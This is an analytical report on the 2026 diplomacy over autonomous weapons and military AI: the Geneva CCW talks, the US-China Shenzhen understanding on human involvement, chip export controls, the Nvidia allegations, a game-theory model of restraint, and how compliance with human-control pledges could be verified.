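Suppose a commander sends a drone to sink landing craft and it sinks a ferry full of civilians. The law forbids attacking civilians, but a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and the commander expected the drone to find landing craft. The engineers built what the navy ordered. The law places duties on states and people, not on machines, so supporters of a treaty see a gap in accountability, as Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva talks, explained in a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). A treaty could place the fault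 in the decision to send the drone, by forbidding commanders to send weapons whose behaviour they could not predict.

Russia was the bluntest opponent of new restrictions in September. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for them and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Russia accepts human control as a principle but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. The United States mostly prefers national controls that follow existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. India also warned against stigmatising new technology.

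The opponents of a new treaty are right that sinking a ferry is already illegal without one. But national rules let each government decide how well its officers must understand a weapon before they use it. Austria's delegate said this would produce "a myriad of national approaches", and the American and Chinese rules already differ widely.

### The two-tier approach and "meaningful human control"

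Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The ban would cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully, for example because their effects are unpredictable. A drone that hunts air-defence radars would be regulated. Its crew might have to keep it over open country, limit its flight to an hour and make sure it attacks only radars.

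The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would make both tiers stricter. An ICRC working paper (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A house becomes a military objective only if, for instance, soldiers are firing from it, and its status can change within an hour. Under the ICRC's proposal, a person would therefore have to decide to attack the house.

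Campaigners want regulation to secure "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but it usually requires that people understand the weapon, limit where, when and against what it operates, and can step in. The main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots, calls users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of such control in its *Statement on Box V* (2026).

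Diplomats have moved away from the word "meaningful". The *Rolling Text* (2025), drafted by the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 the American and Turkish delegates were describing the text as requiring "control and human judgment". Read strictly, "human" in that phrase describes only the judgment. The change may matter little, since France still read the text as saying that humans exercise control, but a government that wanted to leave control to software could cite the new word order.

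### What the expert group agreed in September

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. In 2023 they asked the expert group to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. By the last session, more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

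The report contains the first definition of a lethal autonomous weapon that the CCW's members have agreed on. In den Bosch explained, in another United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon if the people planning the attack give it only a category of target and it decides which objects match, but not if they have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction, so neither set of rules on autonomous weapons would cover a drone swarm sent against one identified flotilla.

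The report also reaffirms the law of war, requires the control and human judgment needed to comply with it, and lists ways to reduce risk. The result disappointed several governments. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama wanted practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control, and France wanted more on testing and on whether a system may alter the limits of its own mission. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control".

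Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still judged the text sufficient to start negotiations. The American delegate also praised it, especially its explanation of why "control and human judgment" are necessary, and China welcomed its adoption. Eleven weeks before Shenzhen, both governments had therefore accepted a written, though not legally binding, text on human control of autonomous weapons that was more demanding than Bessent's "involved".

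### How the review conference ended

The conference of 16–20 November had to decide what to do with the September text. Fifty states led by Ireland wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol. A protocol is an addition to the CCW that binds the states that accept it. Seven of the treaty's strongest supporters, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted to finish within a year. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support.

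The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
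| Saturday, about 2.00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

The two dropped phrases mattered because "negotiate" would have committed states to bargaining over a text, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have fixed what it had to contain. States will now "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. It may not be legally binding, and any member can still block it.

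Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group campaigning for a treaty, blames Washington and Moscow equally in his headline but describes only Russian objections in his account of the last hours. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again drawing on the Guardian, also presents Russia as the main objector. However, Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), listed the United States with Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and reported seeing American and Russian delegates gathered around the Swiss chair as the deadline approached.

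The outcome also resembles what the Americans asked for in September. They wanted several more years of expert work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. Bessent's plan to compare best practices in the SI Dialogue follows the same approach.

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. According to a report carried by ThePrint, In den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss that date. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the Geneva result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

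Campaigners were harsher, with Stop Killer Robots calling the decision a "watered-down mandate". The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says in its headline that "we must take the issue elsewhere", and Løvold agrees. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did that and got treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

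### The General Assembly, the summits and the American declaration

The UN General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but no state can block its resolutions. In December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution reaffirms that armed forces must not use any weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. The United States, which had supported similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024, voted against it, as did Russia. China abstained.

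A separate resolution that autumn asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, while China appears to have abstained. Xi and Biden had accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons only a year earlier. The resolution also covered command and communication systems, which may explain part of the resistance. Still, the votes suggest that the United States and China are more comfortable making such a promise to each other than to the Assembly.

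At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, a government that dislikes the final document can decline to sign it but cannot veto it. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China were not among them. The A Coruña text set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons and clear chains of command. It was not binding, so legal risk cannot fully explain why the United States did not sign.

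The United States also has its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Biden administration launched it in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. It calls for senior officials to oversee "high-consequence" uses of AI, an idea close to Bessent's "major military actions", and for armed forces to train people against automation bias and build systems that they can switch off. The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn from the declaration or done much to promote it.

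The February 2023 version called for "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered warning software, which the Lima pledge does not. The November 2023 version omitted this sentence, so American officials have drafted a stricter rule than either Lima or Shenzhen and then dropped it.

| Forum and latest text | United States | China | Russia |
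|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group's elements, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| CCW mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, November 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| General Assembly on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| General Assembly on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Appears to have abstained | Against |
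| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Author | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |

China's position is the least clear of the three. It welcomed the September report and said it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Because Russia and the United States were resisting, China did not have to reveal how much regulation it would tolerate.

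### The Shenzhen wording beside the Geneva text

| Question | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Expert group's elements, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Military decisions that AI makes | Weapons able to identify, select and attack targets by themselves |
| What must people do? | Be "involved" | Exercise control and judgment, so that attacks comply with the law |
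| Does the size of the action matter? | Yes, no autonomy in "major" actions | No |
| What about civilians? | Not mentioned | Reaffirms the law that protects them |
| What about testing and accountability? | Not mentioned | Includes measures on risk and responsibility |
| Who accepts it? | The United States; China has not confirmed it | All CCW members, by consensus |

Bessent's wording is stricter than the Geneva text on large operations. A drone swarm that chose its own targets and sank an invasion fleet could satisfy the Geneva text if it attacked only warships and its commander could foresee and limit the effects. The same attack would violate a ban on autonomy in major military actions. His wording also covers more than weapons, which were the CCW group's only subject.

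His wording on the human role is weaker. According to the ICRC (2026), an earlier July draft of the elements would have ruled out any autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also asked for systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. An officer could be "involved" in launching a weapon that met none of those conditions.

The two texts differ partly because they address different dangers. The Geneva talks grew out of the law that protects people in war, so a drone that wrongly kills one farmer matters as much as a swarm over the Taiwan Strait. Bessent's focus on major actions makes more sense as a way to keep two nuclear powers from starting a war by accident. A government could follow either text and still cause the harm the other was meant to prevent.

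### A help to the treaty talks, or a way around them

An optimist could argue that the understanding gives the Geneva talks their first limit on autonomy accepted by the leaders of the two strongest AI powers. Diplomats could quote it when the group meets again, and an American delegate would find it awkward to call a ban on autonomy in major actions unworkable after the president had agreed to one. There is a precedent from August 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union gave a disarmament committee in Geneva identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Other states secured changes, and the treaty opened for signature the next year.

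But the superpowers in 1967 wanted a treaty and submitted a full text, while Trump and Xi have published no wording that anyone could submit. All the members of the Geneva talks had already accepted a sentence about human control in September. They lacked a shared willingness to be bound, and the understanding does nothing about that. Russia, which objected to the word "negotiate", is not a party to the understanding. American diplomats showed no sign of softening their position in the hours after Bessent spoke, though instructions rarely change that fast.

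At worst, Washington and Beijing could use the understanding to avoid the treaty talks. Either could tell other governments that the countries with the most advanced military AI have already dealt with the problem. That would suit the Trump administration, which accepts dialogue with China but rejects global governance of AI. Because the understanding concerns major actions between the United States and China, it would not cover the armies already using AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, or help civilians there.

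South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the debate among several forums. They were speaking about alternatives to the CCW in general, but a private arrangement between two great powers carries the same risk. Campaigners could add to that risk by pursuing a treaty outside the CCW. If the United States and China stayed out of a new treaty, as they have with landmines and cluster bombs, the Shenzhen understanding might be the main limit on autonomy that the two shared. Campaigners would then have good reason to want it written down, even if they had a low opinion of it.

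For now the understanding seems unlikely to affect the debate much either way. In the reactions that Løvold and ABC News quoted on 21 November, campaigners and officials discussed the Geneva result but not Shenzhen. The understanding would begin to matter if an American or Chinese delegate proposed Bessent's ban on autonomy in major actions as text for the instrument due by 2028.

### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

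On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach a "Manchester Compact". According to Burnham's office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

Burnham stressed the danger of AI that improves itself without human direction, so the compact is not primarily a weapons proposal. But its principle is almost the same as Xi's line that AI must always stay under human control, so China could endorse it without giving up much. Trump would be harder to persuade, because his government has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham could point out that, by Bessent's account, Trump has accepted a human role in the most dangerous decisions.

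Given its record on weapons, Britain might not champion binding rules. It did not back the Irish-led call for a negotiating mandate in October, and at the September meeting it asked for a way forward with "broad support" but not for a treaty. If the compact did include military AI, Britain would probably aim for a political commitment. Such a commitment would give the Shenzhen principle more signatories and a written text, but no more legal force than it has now.

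## Chip limits, the Nvidia allegations and the AI race

On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule against Chinese use of advanced AI chips took effect. Bessent's department, the Treasury, wrote it with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". China had proposed its own export controls a month earlier, and Congress was investigating how chips from Nvidia, the world's largest chipmaker, had reached China.

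### The rule on rented computing

The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model over the internet. On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at this indirect access. Overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who uses their chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

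Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing to Chinese-owned companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than are used in data centres that train leading models.

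Operators that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because American officials think chips are more likely to be diverted from these countries. Congress may go further. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and some senators want Congress to review licences for sales to China.

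### The H200 and China's orders

The H200 is Nvidia's second-tier AI chip and the best that China can buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China, and that China was trying to develop its own chips and was "probably many years behind".

Nvidia's sales figures only partly support him. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its latest quarter, as Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. If each cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, about a hundred times the new rule's threshold for a data centre. But the sales came to only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

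On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company would ship no more licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). "Paucity" therefore describes the coming months better than the quarter just ended. If Chinese buyers are turning down chips they are allowed to buy, Beijing is accepting slower progress now so that Washington cannot cut off its supply later.

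### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that install restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or an app. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

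Washington is trying to deny China computing power, including from chips that never enter the country. Its November rule also formally repealed Biden-era controls on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Beijing is trying to keep some of its models and methods at home while still letting foreigners use the products. Neither country's measures restrict how its own armed forces may use AI, which is the subject of the Shenzhen understanding.

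### Accusations of theft and hacking

American officials also accuse China of stealing AI and using it for attacks. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* lists the memo among several hostile steps before the visit, including sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike American forces. Trump and Xi still agreed to restart talks on AI.

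Bessent cited cyberattacks that use Chinese models as a reason to keep the American lead, but the Reuters story quotes no example. China usually answers hacking charges by saying that it opposes all cyberattacks and is a major victim of them, but it does not seem to have replied to this remark. The hackers in the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used an American model, so a lead in building models does not by itself stop attackers from using them.

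### The Nvidia allegations

US intelligence agencies suspect that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips, was spying for China. She had a personal relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Trump said the FBI was investigating their ties, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). The spying allegation is unproven. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets, according to JC Post's *Spy scandal* (2026), another Associated Press story. Huang told House investigators in a prepared statement that he did not believe he had ever given her confidential information (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

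China's foreign ministry called the allegation "groundless" and a "smear against China", according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). Three days later, Beijing accused Washington of using the allegation as a pretext for a technological "blockade", according to The New Indian Express' *China says US using spy claims to justify technology 'blockade'* (2026).

Investigators are also asking whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

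Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips into China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed it was happening, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules. His admission makes the smuggling much better established than the spying, but it doesn't settle who was responsible.

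Huang resigned on 12 November, so he was no longer chief executive when Bessent spoke on the 20th. Nvidia reinstated him three days later. Its board said that, based on input from senior levels of the US government, his return posed no national security risk, though a committee of independent directors is still investigating. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Trump called the decision "correct and proper", according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

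AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reports that House Democrats sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a letter dated 19 November asking what influence Nvidia had over the Megaspeed investigation. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up when Trump met Xi. This is plausible, since Xi's government had already rejected them and Trump wanted a friendly meeting. It also suggests that the two leaders can keep a bitter dispute out of talks on other subjects, which must be roughly true for Bessent's claim about the military rule to hold.

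In Congress, however, the subjects are hard to separate. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she had not met a single American who believed "we should let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chip limits are partly meant to weaken the AI that Chinese forces could use in a war.

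### Bessent's argument in three steps

Bessent gave CNBC a conclusion without much reasoning. An argument that would support it runs as follows:

1. A limit on how armed forces use AI is not a limit on how capable their AI can become.
2. Keeping a person involved in military decisions costs neither country its lead.
3. Rivals can therefore agree to keep a person involved while they go on competing.

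The first premise is sound, because countries have competed in making a weapon and still refrained from using it. Chemical weapons are a close parallel. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war but not their production. Britain and Germany both built up large stocks in the Second World War, yet neither used them against the other on the battlefield.

The second premise depends on what "lead" means. If it means having the best models and chips, a human role in military decisions doesn't reduce the lead, because requiring an officer to approve strikes doesn't slow laboratory research. If it means the ability to win a battle, a human role can reduce the lead considerably. The argument depends on the second meaning, since commanders will decide whether to keep the promise based on how much it disadvantages them in combat.

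Gas is a poor guide to how much military advantage a country gives up by obeying a limit on weapons, because gas was unreliable, the wind could blow it back, and the other side could retaliate in kind. The rules on submarines are a better comparison. A 1930 treaty barred submarines from sinking merchant ships before the passengers and crew were safe. To obey, a submarine usually had to surface and give up its main protection. The United States had accepted the rule, but within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor it ordered its navy to wage unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

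### What a few minutes cost in combat

Waiting for a human decision is dangerous when it takes longer than the enemy's weapon takes to arrive. Suppose two warships detect each other at the same moment, and both carry missiles that travel 15 kilometres a minute. One ship's computer fires after 10 seconds, while the other ship's captain takes three minutes to check the contact and approve a shot.

If the ships are 30 kilometres apart, the first missile arrives two minutes and ten seconds after detection. The captain is still 50 seconds from a decision and may never get to fire. At 120 kilometres the missile needs eight minutes, so the captain fires more than five minutes before it lands. The automatic ship still gains something by shooting first, but it can no longer stop the captain from firing back.

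With these figures, the two cases meet at about 42 kilometres, the distance a missile covers in the 170 seconds between the two launches. If the missiles flew four times as fast, the distance would be 170 kilometres. Faster missiles therefore make the second premise false over a much larger area, even if nobody's AI improves.

This example leaves out missile defences and the chance that the contact is an airliner, which is why the captain wanted three minutes. It also does not apply to every military decision. A president who takes an extra hour to decide whether to start a war rarely loses the war because of the delay. The second premise is true of that decision, usually true of a planned strike on a building, and false of a close fight at sea or a drone swarm whose radio links are failing.

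### A two-player example

Game theory can show when two rivals would each keep such a promise out of self-interest. In this example, "restraint" means a country has a person choose the targets in major military actions, and "autonomy" means it lets machines choose them. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

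| | China: restraint | China: autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **United States: restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| **United States: autonomy** | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country gets 3 if both show restraint, because both avoid accidents and runaway escalation. Each gets 1 if both choose autonomy, because neither gains an advantage and both run those risks. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and its rival gets x, the reward for being the only side that uses autonomous systems.

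Suppose Washington expects China to show restraint. Washington gets 3 if it does the same and x if it chooses autonomy. If x is 2, either country would do worse by breaking the promise, so restraint is stable. If x is 4, autonomy is the better choice whatever the other side does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 against a restrained rival and 1 instead of 0 against an autonomous one. Both countries then choose autonomy and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by showing restraint.

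Even an x below 3 does not guarantee restraint. If Washington expects China to choose autonomy, it gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by choosing restraint. Mutual autonomy is therefore stable too, and each country's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If p is the probability that the rival chooses restraint, then restraint yields 3p on average and autonomy yields xp + (1 − p). Restraint is better only when p is greater than 1/(4 − x).

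| x | Confidence needed that the rival will show restraint |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | More than 40 per cent |
| 2 | More than 50 per cent |
| 2.5 | More than 67 per cent |
| 2.9 | More than 91 per cent |
| 3 or more | No level is enough |

Repeated encounters make restraint easier. Suppose x is 5 and both countries choose autonomy permanently once either breaks the promise. The country that breaks it gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later encounter. If the chance of another encounter is always above 50%, each country does better by keeping the promise. American and Chinese ships meet regularly in peacetime, so this reasoning could apply then, provided each side would notice a breach. In a war over Taiwan, commanders might expect the first days to decide everything, and the threat of losing future cooperation would do little to deter them.

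### What moves x

Speed raises x, as the two ships show, and so does jamming, because it disables drones that must wait for a person's approval.

Mistakes lower x, because an autonomous swarm that sinks a neutral ferry or attacks its own side's landing craft may do its owner more harm than good. Forces that can survive a surprise attack also lower x, because the side that acts first cannot win outright. x is therefore probably well below 3 for nuclear weapons, where a machine-ordered launch could bring retaliation that destroys the country that launched.

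If American drones could switch from human approval to autonomy within a minute, China would gain only a minute's advantage by switching first, which lowers x. But Chinese commanders would have less confidence in American restraint, knowing it could end at any moment.

Competition over AI affects both x and trust. The chip limits are meant to keep the United States ahead. If they work, the United States may gain more from letting its machines act alone, and China less, so x would differ between them. Suppose it is 4 for the United States and 2 for China. China would like to keep the promise, but it can see that the United States does better by breaking it, so it chooses autonomy to avoid getting 0. A large enough lead for one country therefore causes both to abandon restraint.

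The November rule may not have this effect on drones, because it targets data centres with the power of hundreds of H200s. A program that recognises a warship can run on a small chip inside the drone, and a ban on renting computing power in Malaysia does little to stop China from making one. The limits matter more for the large models that might plan a campaign or search an enemy's networks for weaknesses.

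Their effect on trust is easier to see. Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks in 2024 over Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks over chips. Trump seems to recognise this risk. ABC News reported that when Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". If the administration did delay chip restrictions to protect the relationship, it treated technology and diplomacy as linked.

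Still, Xi met Trump on the day the rule took effect, and nothing suggests that he threatened to call off the talks on AI. So far the rivalry has not stopped the two governments from discussing limits.

Bessent's claim about competition is mostly right for the rule on launching major operations, because neither country gains much by letting a machine start a war. But his rule against autonomy in major military actions would restrict American and Chinese commanders in the fights where speed matters most. x could easily be above 3 in those fights, and the race to build faster weapons will probably push it higher.

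## Whether anyone could check compliance

A government has good reason to keep people in charge of major attacks only if it is fairly confident that its rival is doing the same. Neither Washington nor Beijing currently has a reliable way to check, because human involvement depends on software settings, orders and habits.

An American captain watching forty drones take off from a Chinese ship could not tell by looking whether they would wait for an officer to approve each attack or choose targets by themselves. The crew can also switch from one setting to the other in seconds. How carefully officers review targets depends on their orders as well as the software. Two fleets can run identical software, with officers in one ordered to question every target and officers in the other ordered to approve every target the software selects. Even under strict orders, tired officers may get into the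 habit of clicking "yes".

### What nuclear inspectors can count

Missiles are much easier to check. Under the now-expired New START treaty, the United States and Russia regularly exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, each with its own identification number. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened its nose to let them count the warheads, which stayed under covers. The latest figures exchanged add up to 2,893 deployed warheads, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). The same paper notes that past treaties mostly verified the destruction of missiles and bombers rather than of warheads, whose designs are secret.

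*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), by two researchers at an American government laboratory, points out that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements sometimes used to verify arms treaties. It gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors were not allowed to see the warheads, but the two missiles carried them in different arrangements, so a detector could tell the missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. The paper adds that methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between experts.

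Inspectors could also arrive too late to find a forbidden setting. If a tenth of a country's drones had the setting and inspectors tested 20 at random, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰), but only if nobody changed the drones before the inspectors arrived. Adding warheads to a missile force takes weeks of work that satellites may notice, whereas an owner could correct the setting on every drone while the inspectors' plane was in the air and change it back after they left.

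Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, describes two more obstacles in a joint American and Chinese collection, Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. First, the same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Second, a country that opened its systems enough for others to check them might also show an enemy how to defeat them. The Shenzhen understanding is even harder to check, because an observer who knew that a drone used AI still would not know whether a person or the software had chosen its target.

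Most research on verifying AI agreements is about building and running very large models, rather than human involvement in military decisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets the sensible standard that checks should make it hard to lie without getting caught, but it focuses on general-purpose AI and leaves out autonomous weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of checks on large-scale development and deployment, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

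Some of these researchers are hopeful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes one of them, Baker, who thinks that with preparation the difficulties could shrink to levels "successfully managed in nuclear arms control". That is believable for data centres, which are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Chips are harder than nuclear material to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. But even successful monitoring of chips and data centres would do little to verify the Shenzhen understanding, because an inspector could account for every advanced chip in China without learning whether an officer approved an attack.

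### Measures that stop short of inspection

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) wrote in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel announced in September were not arms control, because they had no means of verification or enforcement. She thought it more useful to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Similar measures could support the Shenzhen understanding, and the table lists the main ones available.

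| Measure | What it would show | Secrets at risk | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | What officers are supposed to do | Few, since the government chooses what to print | Give secret orders that differ |
| Exchanged definitions | Whether both sides mean the same by "involved" or "major" | Few, if they leave out technical limits | Accept a word and apply it narrowly |
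| Notice of exercises | Where and when drone swarms will fly | Numbers, tactics and radio signals | Practise the forbidden attacks in simulators |
| Tamper-evident approval records | Who approved a strike, and when | Targets, intelligence and the pace of work | Leave strikes out, or make approval automatic |
| Joint inquiry after an incident | How one particular attack happened | Sensor data and software faults | Hide evidence or refuse to take part |
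| Crisis lines | What the other government says happened | Few | Lie, or not pick up |
| Unofficial expert talks | How the other side's specialists think | Few, since most participants lack access | Send people who only repeat the official line |

Published doctrine would help most on the Chinese side, since the Pentagon already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons. A Chinese equivalent would not prove that officers followed it, but it would make secret orders to the contrary riskier, because any officer who received such orders might leak them.

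Exchanging definitions has been harder than it sounds. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that American and Chinese specialists have been compiling parallel glossaries, with each side writing its own definitions. The project began in August 2024, and the latest addition dates from January 2026. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two teams had not yet finalised a common glossary, and that "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms, although the Chinese side had begun to define it. Governments would find the task harder, because their lawyers and generals would have to work with the resulting definitions.

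Kahl proposes that the two countries notify each other before peacetime exercises with drone swarms, then share the safety lessons. Each country would probably watch the other's exercises by satellite and from ships anyway. Advance notice would mainly keep a captain from mistaking an exercise for an attack, and would do little to show whether a human picks the targets.

CNAS (2024) raised the related question of whether uncrewed vehicles could use standard signals or markings to show how autonomous they are. In peacetime, such a signal might tell a captain whether an approaching drone has a pilot who can answer a warning. In a war, no commander would broadcast that information, and a drone could send a false signal at any time.

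### Records of who approved a strike

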